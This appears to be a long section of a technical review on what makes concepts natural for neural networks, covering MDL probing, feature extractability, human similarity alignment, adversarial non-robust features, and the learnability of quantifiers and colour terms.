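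Their theoretical example is the parity of certain bits in the input. One representation is simply the correct label, flipped at random some of the time. The other is the raw input. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits and the flips happen 10% of the time. With the noisy label, each correct label costs 0.47 bits, however many examples the probe has seen. With the raw input, a probe that solves the equations exactly pays 1,000 bits in total to identify the relevant bits and nothing afterwards. The noisy label gives a shorter code up to about 2,130 examples, and the raw input gives a shorter one beyond that. (A probe trained by gradient descent might never solve the equations.)

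The same reversal occurs in practice. Whitney and colleagues applied Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probe to ELMo, with a tolerance of 0.1 for the two measures on the right. Code lengths are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| ELMo layer | Code for 461 labels | Code for 474,838 labels | Surplus description length | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | over 40,883 | over 474,838 |
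| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code for 461 labels and by far the longest for 474,838.

Researchers sometimes correct for dataset size by dividing the uniform code length by the online one, as *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) does to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. This compression score makes the units comparable, but the ranking can still change with size. In the worked example, B scores higher than A after 100 labels (1.82 to 1.22), but A scores higher after 1,000 (2.84 to 2.70). Comparing only datasets of equal size is safer, as *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) does after observing that code lengths are roughly proportional to the number of examples, though the result still holds only for that size.

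### Surplus description length and ε-sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues proposed two replacements that require the researcher to say in advance what counts as having learned the concept. Let L(*i*) be the probe's expected loss on new inputs after training on *i* labels, and let ε be the highest loss the researcher will accept. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above this tolerance:

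SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over all i.

The ε-sample complexity is the smallest number of labels for which L(*i*) is at most ε. It is the sample complexity from earlier, applied to a probe and measured in loss. Neither measure changes once the dataset is large enough for the probe to reach a loss of ε. With a smaller dataset, both give a lower bound. For example, none of the ELMo layers reached a loss of 0.1 with 461 labels, so neither measure ranked them.

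For A and B, suppose the loss stays constant within each block.

| Tolerance (bits per label) | SDL, A | SDL, B | Labels needed, A | Labels needed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 bits | 5 bits | 100 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 52 bits | at least 70 bits | 100 | at least 1,000 |

B is easier to learn than A when the tolerance is loose, but harder when it is strict. A ranking that depends on the tolerance is better than one that depends on dataset size, because a tolerance has a clear meaning and dataset size is often arbitrary.

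Choosing a tolerance is harder when comparing concepts. If annotators disagree about B so often that no probe can get below 0.35 bits per label, B's score is infinite at a tolerance of 0.3, even if the model represents B's clear cases perfectly. Whitney and colleagues suggest using the loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs as the tolerance. Applied to concepts, this would give each one its own tolerance, so a difference in scores could come from the tolerances as well as the activations.

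Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) object in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that surplus description length requires knowing the lowest achievable loss and, in principle, having unlimited data. The researcher needs to know the lowest achievable loss only if they use it as the tolerance. Their alternative, excess description length, is the online code length minus *n* times the trained model's loss on test data. If the final losses for A and B are 0.3 and 0.35, the excess description length is 52 bits for A and 20 bits for B.

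Excess description length measures how much the model learned from the labels that carries over to new inputs. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is zero for random labels, because the model's loss on new inputs never improves. However, it is also zero for a concept that the model predicts perfectly before training. A low value can therefore mean either that the concept is very natural for the model or that the model can't learn it, and only the final loss distinguishes these cases. Like online code length, the value also depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples. Averaging over several random orders reduces the dependence on order.

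### Predicting which feature a fine-tuned model will use

A short code doesn't establish that a model uses the concept, and neither does high linear decodability. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) therefore supplements MDL probing of a time-series model with a test that erases the concept. Code length may still predict which concepts a model will start to use after further training.

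After fine-tuning to classify whether one sentence implies another, the language model BERT tends to predict that it does if the two share their words. For instance, it predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two factors determine which feature a fine-tuned model relies on. One is the feature's extractability, which they measured by online code length, and the other is the strength of the evidence in the fine-tuning data. They paired a target feature, which always gives the correct label, with a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it. They measured the evidence as the proportion of training examples that have the spurious feature without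 the target. Relative extractability is the code length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target, so a value above 1 means the target is easier to extract.

They first trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2.

| Target feature | Code length (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
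|---|---|---|
| contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| begins with the same number twice | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| has the same number twice in a row | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| first number equals last number | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The uniform code would take 200 kilobits. The last two codes are longer because probes trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident errors on the blocks that followed. The network made no errors when the target was "contains the number 1", even though only 0.1% of the training examples counted against the spurious feature, but it still failed when the target was "first number equals last number" and a large proportion of the examples did.

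Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest proportion of counterexamples in the training data that led to nearly perfect performance. The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

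This is good evidence that code length measures something about inductive bias, because it is measured by learning each feature separately and still predicts which one the model uses when the two compete. But Lovering and colleagues let all of a model's weights change while measuring code length, so their measure is closer to ease of learning by fine-tuning than to a property of fixed activations. The 20 pairs also come from only three grammatical phenomena. Lovering and colleagues note that their results do not establish causation, and suggest using intermediate training to change a feature's extractability and then testing whether the model's later use of that feature changes too.

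*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar bias when training used rewards in place of correct labels. It measured each code length with five random seeds, and the results sometimes varied widely, with one relative extractability of 2.06 ± 0.42. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending the idea of extractability to learning from examples in a prompt is not straightforward. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods meant to stop models from relying on a spurious feature can make that feature easier to extract. A feature's extractability after fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to whether the fine-tuned model uses it.

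*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers an explanation of how extractability and evidence trade off. It treats a learner as a compressor that switches to a more complex feature once the bits saved on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe the model. Suppose a rule based on the spurious feature takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of examples, so that each label takes an average of 0.47 bits to encode. If the target rule takes 100 bits to describe and is never wrong, the learner should switch to it after about 190 examples. If the spurious rule is wrong on 1% of examples, the learner should switch after about 1,110, and if it is never wrong, the learner should not switch at all. The paper reports that this account accurately predicted which features networks used on partly synthetic datasets.

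### How label codes differ from descriptions of the concept

The phrase "minimum description length" suggests that MDL probing measures the length of the shortest formula for a concept. The two are related but not the same. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) writes the shortest code that sends a rule and then the labels as

min over rules f of [L(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)],

where L(*f*) is the description length of the rule and the second term is the cost of the labels *Y* given the inputs *X* and the rule. If the best rule predicts every label with certainty, the second term is zero and only the rule's description remains. In MDL probing, the rules are probes that work on a model's activations, so the activations take the place of the basic properties in a language of thought.

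The length of a label code depends on what the model has learned, unlike the length of a formula. For example, the code for "red if and only if large" can be as short as the one for "red" if the activations include the product of size and colour. A pretrained model has features that pick out dogs, so "dog" may have a short label code even if it has no manageable formula in terms of pixels.

A concept with a short formula can also have a long label code. "First number equals last number" takes only three symbols in a language with names for the two positions and an equals sign, but it had the longest code in Lovering and colleagues' synthetic experiment.

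Label codes also depend on how often each kind of input occurs. An exception that occurs once in a million inputs lengthens a concept's description, but it doesn't make the concept harder to learn in practice and usually won't change the label code. Donoway and colleagues point out more generally that learning a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs reduces the average loss by only π × Δ bits.

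Shi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization*, used a measure that falls between the two. They counted the fewest of an image network's own attributes needed to tell a concept apart from the others in its dataset. The count was low for simple toy bricks, highest for animals in one dataset and low again for the varied photographs of ImageNet. The count depends on the network, as a label code does, but it doesn't grow with the number of labels. It also depends on which other concepts are in the dataset, because telling a dog from a canteen takes fewer attributes than telling it from a wolf.

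*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) points out that all these scores depend on both what the activations contain and the complexity and biases of the probe that reads them. Li also gives an example in which the data that compress well are not the data that help a model learn a given concept. One set of artificial sequences had a highly repetitive background but contained the pattern that determined the label in only 10% of cases. Another had a less regular background and contained the pattern in 95% of cases. A compression score based on how well a model predicted the sequences ranked the first set higher in all three training runs. But when Li changed the background, a probe for the label was more accurate with the model trained on the second set in two of the three runs. This result counts against using the overall compressibility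 of a model's training data to explain why a concept is natural for that model. It doesn't count directly against MDL probing, which compresses a concept's labels and not the sequences themselves.

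## Agreement with human concepts

Researchers can calculate description length, ease of learning and both probing scores without asking whether people have the concept. Human agreement depends on whether they do, but "having" a concept can mean several things. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this standard, "red if and only if large" is a human concept, since anyone who has read its definition can use it. Studies of naturalness need a measure that comes in degrees, and have used agreement between annotators, whether the concept has a common word, fit with people's similarity judgments, and how easily people learn it.

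### Where the measures disagree

To measure agreement between annotators, researchers have several people label the same items. The raw percentage can mislead, because two annotators who each say yes to 90% of items at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators agree on 90% of items, Cohen's κ is 0.80 when each says yes to half the items, but only 0.44 when each says yes to 10%. Agreement also doesn't show whether a language has a word for the concept. Annotators who know the rule for "red if and only if large" would agree on almost every object, although English has no word for it, while people disagree about whether chess is a "sport".

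The easiest thing to check is whether a concept has a common word, using a dictionary or word counts from text. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, cites an argument that people almost certainly have many more concepts than words. He also gives examples of words that group things with little apparent similarity, such as "mammal", which covers both whales and bats. In 2006, astronomers voted to change what "planet" covers, which did not change how similar Pluto is to anything else.

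For similarity judgments, one can count how often people find two members of a concept more alike than either is to a non-member. "Mammal" would score badly by this measure, since most people shown a whale, a bat and a shark would probably group the whale with the shark. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that similarity has no single definition and that human judgments of it vary with context, so the score may also depend on what else people are shown.

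Ease of learning for people can be measured by counting the trials or errors before they sort the items correctly. Hampton describes a 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, who made two random patterns of nine dots and distorted them. People found it fairly easy to sort the distorted patterns by which original they resembled, even if they had never seen the originals. No language has a word for either group. By contrast, people typically struggle to find a rule such as "has at least two of these three features".

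A concept can be easier for people to learn than another even though its members are less alike, as the eight objects from the first section illustrate. Two different objects share 1.29 of their three attributes on average. The average is 1.5 for two members of "at least two of red, large and circle", but only 1.0 for two members of "red if and only if large". Members of the second concept are therefore less alike than objects picked at random, yet people learned concepts of its type more easily than concepts of the first type in the experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins.

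### Odd-one-out judgments

Much recent work comparing people with neural networks uses similarity judgments from the odd-one-out task. A participant sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Participants don't have to name the objects or rate them on a scale, which different people might use differently.

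The pictures usually come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object, each named by a concrete English noun. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. They also gave 1,000 of the triplets to 25 people each to measure how consistent the answers were, and estimated from these data that no model could match more than 67.2% of all answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If 15 of the 25 people pick the same object, for example, a model that also picks it matches only 60% of the answers.

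The researcher compares the network's activations for the three pictures, pairs the two with the most similar activations, and takes the third as the network's odd one out. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) did this for a wide range of pretrained vision models in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs had almost no correlation with how often they matched people's choices (r = 0.099). AlexNet, an early image network with an ImageNet accuracy of 56.5%, matched 50.5% of the choices. A large version of CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, had an ImageNet accuracy of 83.9% but matched only 46.7%. The training data and objective had a large effect on how often a model matched people's choices, but its architecture and size had essentially none.

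The researchers then fitted a linear transformation of each model's activations to people's choices and tested it on triplets of objects left out of the fitting. The same CLIP model's score rose from 46.7% to 60.6%, about 80% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. All the image-and-text models scored between 60% and 61.5%, though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images.

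The score before fitting shows whether the model's own similarities resemble people's, and the score after fitting shows whether human similarities can be read linearly from its activations. Fitting also hides differences between models. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that correlations between the similarity structures of different models were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting, and that fitting the models to human choices made these structures converge towards a shared one. A high score after fitting is therefore weak evidence that the model organizes objects as people do.

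Random triplets also test fine distinctions less well than broad ones. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that when the three objects are random, people mostly rely on broad categories, such as animals or food, rather than fine details. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, therefore collected separate judgments for triplets with objects from broadly different categories, triplets with all three objects from the same category, and triplets where the task was to spot the object from a different category.

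They also tried to make models more human-like by fitting one model to the THINGS judgments, using it to produce artificial judgments for a huge number of ImageNet triplets, and fine-tuning other models on the artificial judgments. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which models chose the same object as the majority of people.

| Triplets | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
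|---|---|---|---|
| broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| one object from another category | 82.0–93.7% (classifiers and models trained to match images with captions) | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Some scores exceed the agreement among people because it is easier to match a majority than an individual. The 36.1% score came from an image classifier that performed close to chance on broad categories. Its activations placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A model can therefore learn human labels even when the similarities between its activations differ greatly from those people perceive. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two newer models that handle both text and images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better pretrained vision models but did clearly worse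 than the fine-tuned ones.

A simple training task can have a similar effect. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 labels with between 2 and 64 broad ones. To make the labels, they found the directions in which a pretrained model's activations varied most and split the images at the median along each direction, so three splits give eight classes. They then compared the similarities in the networks' representations with those in a model of 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices.

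Networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched human similarity judgments better than networks trained on all 1,000 classes, and better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. The advantage over the 1,000-class network held for 82% of the object concepts, and it remained when the eight-class network saw only 10,000 images, about 1% of the full training set. Human choices on these triplets mostly reflect broad categories, so they favor a network trained only on broad distinctions. The result doesn't show that such a network would do better on triplets drawn from a single category.

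Language models also partly match human concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested concept representations derived from language models on the THINGS triplets and found that they remained below the 67.7% ceiling.

### Human alignment and few-shot learning

A model should learn human concepts more easily if its similarities between items resemble people's similarity judgments. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) worked out how strong this effect should be and predicted that it would not simply increase with alignment.

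In their theory, a teacher tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions of the form "is it closer to *j* than to *k*?" Suppose the student's own similarities would give the opposite answer with probability ε. Each of the teacher's answers then conveys only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With perfect alignment, C is 1. If ε is 10%, the student needs 1.9 times as many answers, and if it is 30%, 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. But at 90% the factor is 1.9 again, because a student who usually disagrees with the teacher can reverse every answer. Learning from few examples should therefore have a U-shaped relation to alignment, with the worst performance in the middle.

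Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 vision models align with people, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They trained small classifiers on each model's features with 1 to 80 labelled examples of each class in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The five most aligned models did best, but the five least aligned did better than the five closest to the average. They found the same pattern when they tested recognition of ImageNet classes in paintings, toys and other renditions. With alignment measured by Pearson correlation, accuracy was 61.6% for the most aligned models, 39.2% for the middle group and 51.3% for the least aligned.

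Across all models, alignment explained about 20% of the variance in performance with one example per class. The relation was weaker for photographs of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment.

The evidence is better for the high-alignment side of the U than for the low side. The theory predicts the worst performance when the model and people agree on half the questions. In the experiment, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how far each model's alignment was from the average of the 491 models, which need not correspond to 50% agreement. A model with unusually low alignment may be unrelated to human judgments rather than opposed to them, and the theory gives no reason for such a model to learn well. The BEiT models had very low alignment and high few-shot performance throughout, so the low side may partly reflect how they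 are built or trained. Later work sometimes leaves out the U-shape. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), for example, cites the study for the claim that models with higher human alignment are better at few-shot learning.

Changing a model's alignment and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than comparing models that differ in many ways. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned models on simulated human judgments, accuracy with one labelled example per class improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On photographs of pets, one model's accuracy rose to 2.7 times what it had been.

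These experiments vary the model and keep the concepts fixed, all of which are human categories. They show that human-like similarities help a model learn human concepts. An experiment would have to vary the concepts to show that a given model learns human concepts more easily than other concepts.

### Features that networks learn and people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that networks can learn without human agreement. Ilyas and colleagues called a feature of an image non-robust if it helps to predict the label but a tiny, deliberate change to the image can reverse it. To test whether a network can learn from such features alone, they built a training set of images whose labels look wrong to people.

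1. They took a CIFAR-10 photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a different class, such as "frog".
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the image as a frog. To people it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled the changed image "frog".
4. They trained a new network on these images only and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

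In one version they chose the new class at random, so what people see in the image doesn't help to predict the label. In the other, they gave each class the label of the next one in a fixed order, so every dog was labeled "frog". They repeated the experiment with a nine-class version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
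|---|---|---|
| ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| changed images, next class in order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most informative, because a network that had learned what dogs look like would call every ordinary dog a frog. To label ordinary dogs correctly, the network had to rely on patterns that occur both in the small pixel changes and in unaltered photographs of dogs.

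Several comments followed the same year. Gabriel Goh showed that some robust features leak into the random version and account for a small part of its accuracy, but found no evidence of this in the fixed-order version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features of this kind, so the explanation doesn't cover all adversarial examples.

Philosophers disagree about whether networks that use such features have learned concepts. Buckner suggests that predictive features unknown to people could teach us something new about natural kinds. According to Freiesleben, Florian Boge argues that networks develop only "functional concept proxies", which play the role of a concept in certain inferences without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. But Boge agrees with Buckner that some of these proxies may correspond to meaningful scientific concepts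 that people don't have. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

The experiment shows that a network can learn a rule and generalize it to new images even when people cannot see what the rule depends on. Human agreement is therefore not necessary for learnability. The experiment does not show that non-robust features are easier to learn than visible ones, since it didn't compare how quickly networks learn the two. The labels also weren't free of human influence, because the hidden patterns were useful only for predicting human categories such as "dog" and "frog". The one-pixel rule that Atanov and colleagues invented is a cleaner case because it corresponds to no human category.

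### Inheritance or convergence

When a network's concepts match human ones, there are two main explanations. The first is that a model can pick up human concepts from its training data, because people wrote the labels, captions and web text it learns from. ImageNet's classes, for example, come from WordNet, a database of English words. The second is that people and networks converge on the same concepts because they learn from the same world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Either would make human concepts easier for a pretrained model to learn, so a correlation between human agreement and learnability does not distinguish between them.

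Models trained without labels or captions offer a partial test of whether models converge on human concepts. In the judgments that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected in 2024, one such model, DINOv1, matched people on 62.9% of triplets from a single category, while an image classifier trained on human labels matched them on 46.0%. On triplets from broadly different categories, DINOv1's successor, DINOv2, had the best score before fine-tuning, and the same classifier had the worst. Classifiers did well on triplets with one object from another category, a task close to what labels teach. So did models trained to match images with captions, but a model trained to write captions matched people on only 70.4% of these triplets. These results suggest that a model can learn the boundaries of human categories from labels without learning which things people judge to be similar. But they don't establish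 convergence, since people took and selected the photographs that DINO learned from.

Mehta and Bonner's results are also mixed evidence for convergence. An eight-class label carries at most 3 bits, so a network inherits very little information from each one. However, the labels came from models such as CLIP, which had already learned from captions. Networks trained on eight classes that people defined by whether things are natural, large and found indoors also matched human similarity judgments better than networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When the classes came from raw pixels, the networks matched activity in the visual cortex of people and monkeys less well than untrained networks did, so the broadest statistical patterns in the pixels are not enough to produce the match. The strongest support for convergence is that labels derived from DINOv3, a model that learns without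 labels, produced similar trends.

In a larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked for concepts that many models share. For each of 162 vision models, it used 50 dimensions to describe the similarities between images. Each dimension gives every image a score of zero or more, and the high-scoring images might all be animals, for example, or share a texture. The study then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Human raters found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the dimensions least common to other models, compared with 4% of the most common ones, which mostly reflected meaningful categories. No single factor in architecture, training objective or training data explained which models had more shared dimensions.

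Models with more of these shared dimensions also better predicted human odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76) and activity in the macaque visual cortex (r = 0.74). The macaque result is hard to explain by concepts inherited from language, because monkeys don't learn from captions. But it could still reflect a bias that people share with other primates, and the images showed objects chosen because they have English names. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models favour tasks people find useful. The shared dimensions matched only 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for the less shared half and 33% for guessing. The less shared dimensions contributed just as much to each model's similarities, which means that much of what these models represent is neither common to them nor recognizable to people.

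Language models make the two explanations even harder to separate. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which ChatGPT-3.5, a text model, and Gemini Pro Vision, which also takes images, made odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects. The dimensions that best explained the models' choices were interpretable and strongly aligned with those derived from people. A text model can learn that cats resemble dogs only from what people have written, which makes inheritance seem the natural explanation. A learner could in principle also recover the similarity from the facts about cats and dogs that people's descriptions contain.

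The balance between inheritance and convergence probably varies by concept. Hampton distinguishes concepts grounded in the physical world from concepts that depend on social convention, and the 2022 results of Muttenthaler and colleagues fit this division fairly well. Human similarity judgments about food and animals were easy to recover from most networks, but those about royal or sports-related objects were harder, especially from models trained only on ImageNet. The models that did much better on sports had learned either from captions or from about three billion images labelled with some 30,000 human categories. A basketball and a hockey stick share few visible properties, so a network probably has to learn that they belong together from the way people label, describe or photograph them.

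## Quantifiers and colour words as a direct comparison of measures

Researchers can more easily tell what a network inherits from people if the network has never seen human data. Quantifiers, the meanings of expressions such as "every", "most" or "at least three", are well suited to such a test. Linguists have a good idea of which quantifiers the world's languages express with a simple word and which they never do, which gives a measure of human agreement. If a network trained from scratch on artificial examples learns the first kind faster, it can't have picked up the preference from text or captions. Quantifiers also have exact definitions, so researchers can list the possible meanings and measure each one's description length and how easy it is to learn.

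### Three properties of quantifier words

The sentence "At least three of the dots are red" relates two sets, the dots (A) and the red things (B). Every object is in one of four zones: red dots, dots that aren't red, red things that aren't dots, and everything else. A quantifier, here "at least three", is a concept that sorts situations into those where the sentence is true and those where it is false.

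A quantifier is upward monotone if a true sentence stays true when more things join B. "At least 3" is an example, because turning another dot red can't make the sentence false. "At most 2" is downward monotone, since a true sentence stays true when things leave B. "An even number" is neither. A quantifier is quantitative if its truth depends only on how many objects are in each zone. "At least 3" is quantitative but "the first 3" is not, because rearranging the dots can change the answer. A quantifier is conservative if only the members of A matter:

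Q(A, B) is true exactly when Q(A, A ∩ B) is true.

"Every dog is brown" means the same as "every dog is a brown dog", so "every" is conservative. "Only dogs are brown" doesn't mean the same as "only dogs are brown dogs", which is trivially true.

In 1981, Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that all simple determiners (words like "every" and "some" that combine with a noun) are conservative and either monotone or a conjunction of monotone quantifiers. "Exactly three", for instance, is the conjunction of "at least three" and "at most three". Other linguists added that simple determiners are quantitative. The word "only" would be a counterexample to conservativity if it were a determiner, but linguists usually reply that it is an adverb.

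These properties rule out almost all possible quantifiers. Three objects can be arranged in the four zones in 4³ = 64 ways, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible quantifiers, or about 18 quintillion. Of these, 1,048,576 are quantitative, 1,024 are also conservative, and only 224 are monotone as well.

### The 2019 learning experiments

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019), in *Learnability and semantic universals*, tested whether networks learn quantifiers with these properties faster. They used LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Each sequence described up to 20 objects. For each object, the network received four numbers, a 1 for the object's zone and 0s for the other three, plus a label for the quantifier. It then predicted whether the sentence was true.

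Each network learned two quantifiers at once, one with the property and one without. The researchers balanced true and false examples and usually ran 30 networks per pair. For each quantifier, they recorded the first training step at which accuracy on new situations was above 95% and its average over the rest of training was too. (They lowered the threshold to 93% for "the last 3", which many networks never learned to 95%.)

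They report *t* statistics. Dividing a *t* statistic by the square root of the number of runs gives an effect size, which is the average difference in learning time divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

| With the property | Without it | Property | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 4 | at least 6 or at most 2 | monotone | 1.7 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| at most 3 | at least 6 or at most 2 | monotone | 2.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
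| at least 3 | the first 3 | quantitative | 1.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| at least 3 | the last 3 | quantitative | 4.8 | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| not all | not only | conservative | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| most | more As than Bs | conservative | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The first four effect sizes are very large, but they measure how consistent the difference was across runs, not how many extra steps the harder quantifier took.

A simple alternative explanation for the monotonicity result is the number of boundaries in each quantifier. "At least 4" has one boundary, between 3 and 4, while "at least 6 or at most 2" has two. From the way the researchers generated their examples, I estimate that the one-boundary rule "at most 2" would be about 88% accurate on the second quantifier.

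A network therefore has to find the second boundary to reach 95%, and the gap between the two quantifiers might have been smaller with a lower threshold. The pair also doesn't test convexity. "At least 6 or at most 2" is the negation of the convex quantifier "between 3 and 5", and a network that answers true or false can learn a concept and its negation equally easily.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik considered the objection that complexity explains their results. They replied that no precise and robust measure of semantic complexity existed, so learnability by a network could serve as one. In *Ease of learning explains semantic universals* (2020), they likewise measure simplicity by ease of learning. This definition is reasonable for explaining which meanings have words, but simplicity can't then explain ease of learning, because the two are defined as the same thing.

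### Why conservativity made no difference

The input encoding probably guaranteed the null result for "not all" and "not only". "Not all" is true if the sequence contains at least one A that isn't a B, and "not only" is true if it contains at least one B that isn't an A. Swapping the labels of these two zones turns one task into the other. Because the network starts with random weights and the zones are equally common in the data, neither quantifier should be faster to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik expected this outcome and described the experiment as a sanity check.

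They also suggested that a network might come to favour conservative quantifiers if most of the quantifiers in its training data were conservative. Mhasawade, Szabó and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity*, working from an earlier version of the study. They gave an LSTM 6,000 examples of each of four quantifiers and 750 examples each of "all", which is conservative, and "only", which is not. They ran five versions of the experiment, varying the number of conservative quantifiers among the four from zero to four.

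Average final accuracy was 91.17% for "all" and 91.16% for "only", and the two did not differ significantly at any of the 61 points in training the researchers checked in each version. Their correction for multiple tests was strict enough to miss small differences, but a large one is unlikely given how close the final accuracies were. Even a network trained on four conservative quantifiers did not learn to ignore the Bs outside A. The same networks learned "not all" faster than "most", which the researchers attribute to complexity, since "most" requires comparing two quantities.

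### Convexity and colour words

Colour words allow a similar test in a different domain. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's 2020 study used CIELab, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances approximate how different colours look to people. They generated many artificial colour systems, each dividing the space into seven categories, and measured the convexity of each category X as

|X| / |ConvexHull(X)|,

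where the convex hull is the smallest convex region containing X. A category with 300 colours whose hull contains 400 scores 0.75, and a fully convex one scores 1. The score for a whole system was a weighted average over its categories.

They then trained simple networks to name the category of individual colours and tested them on new colours after a fixed amount of training. The networks were more accurate on more convex systems. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that convexity predicted accuracy better than other simple geometric properties, and that the result held after controlling for linear separability.

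This control matters because any two convex categories that don't overlap can be separated by a plane. Networks might therefore have learned convex systems more easily only because the boundaries between categories were simpler. The control makes this explanation less likely, though a statistical adjustment is weaker evidence than a comparison of systems with equal separability and different convexity.

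Gerhard Jäger found in 2010, using data from many languages, that real colour words tend to name convex regions of this space. The networks had never seen those words, so the words can't explain the result. But people's judgments of colour similarity shaped the space. If its coordinates were scrambled, different categories would be convex, and a network would probably find different systems easy. The study shows that convexity helps a network that starts with something like human colour perception, but not how much of the effect comes from the encoding.

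### Description length and compression

In *Quantifiers Satisfying Semantic Universals Have Shorter Minimal Description Length* (2023), Iris van de Pol and colleagues tested whether simplicity could explain the quantifier properties. They generated tens of thousands of quantifiers in a language of thought with logical operators and set operations. For monotonicity, quantity and conservativity alike, quantifiers with the property had shorter descriptions on average than quantifiers without it.

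Conservative quantifiers have shorter descriptions on average, but individual quantifiers can tie. "Not all" and "not only" have equally short formulas, A \ B ≠ ∅ and B \ A ≠ ∅, where A \ B is the set of As that are not Bs and ∅ is the empty set. For this pair, description length matches the LSTM results.

The same researchers also estimated Kolmogorov complexity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure of how much a string repeats earlier parts of itself. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report in *Cognitive Thermometers* that monotone quantifiers were again simpler, but quantifiers with the other properties were often more complex. They add that how quantifiers are written as strings can change which ones count as simpler.

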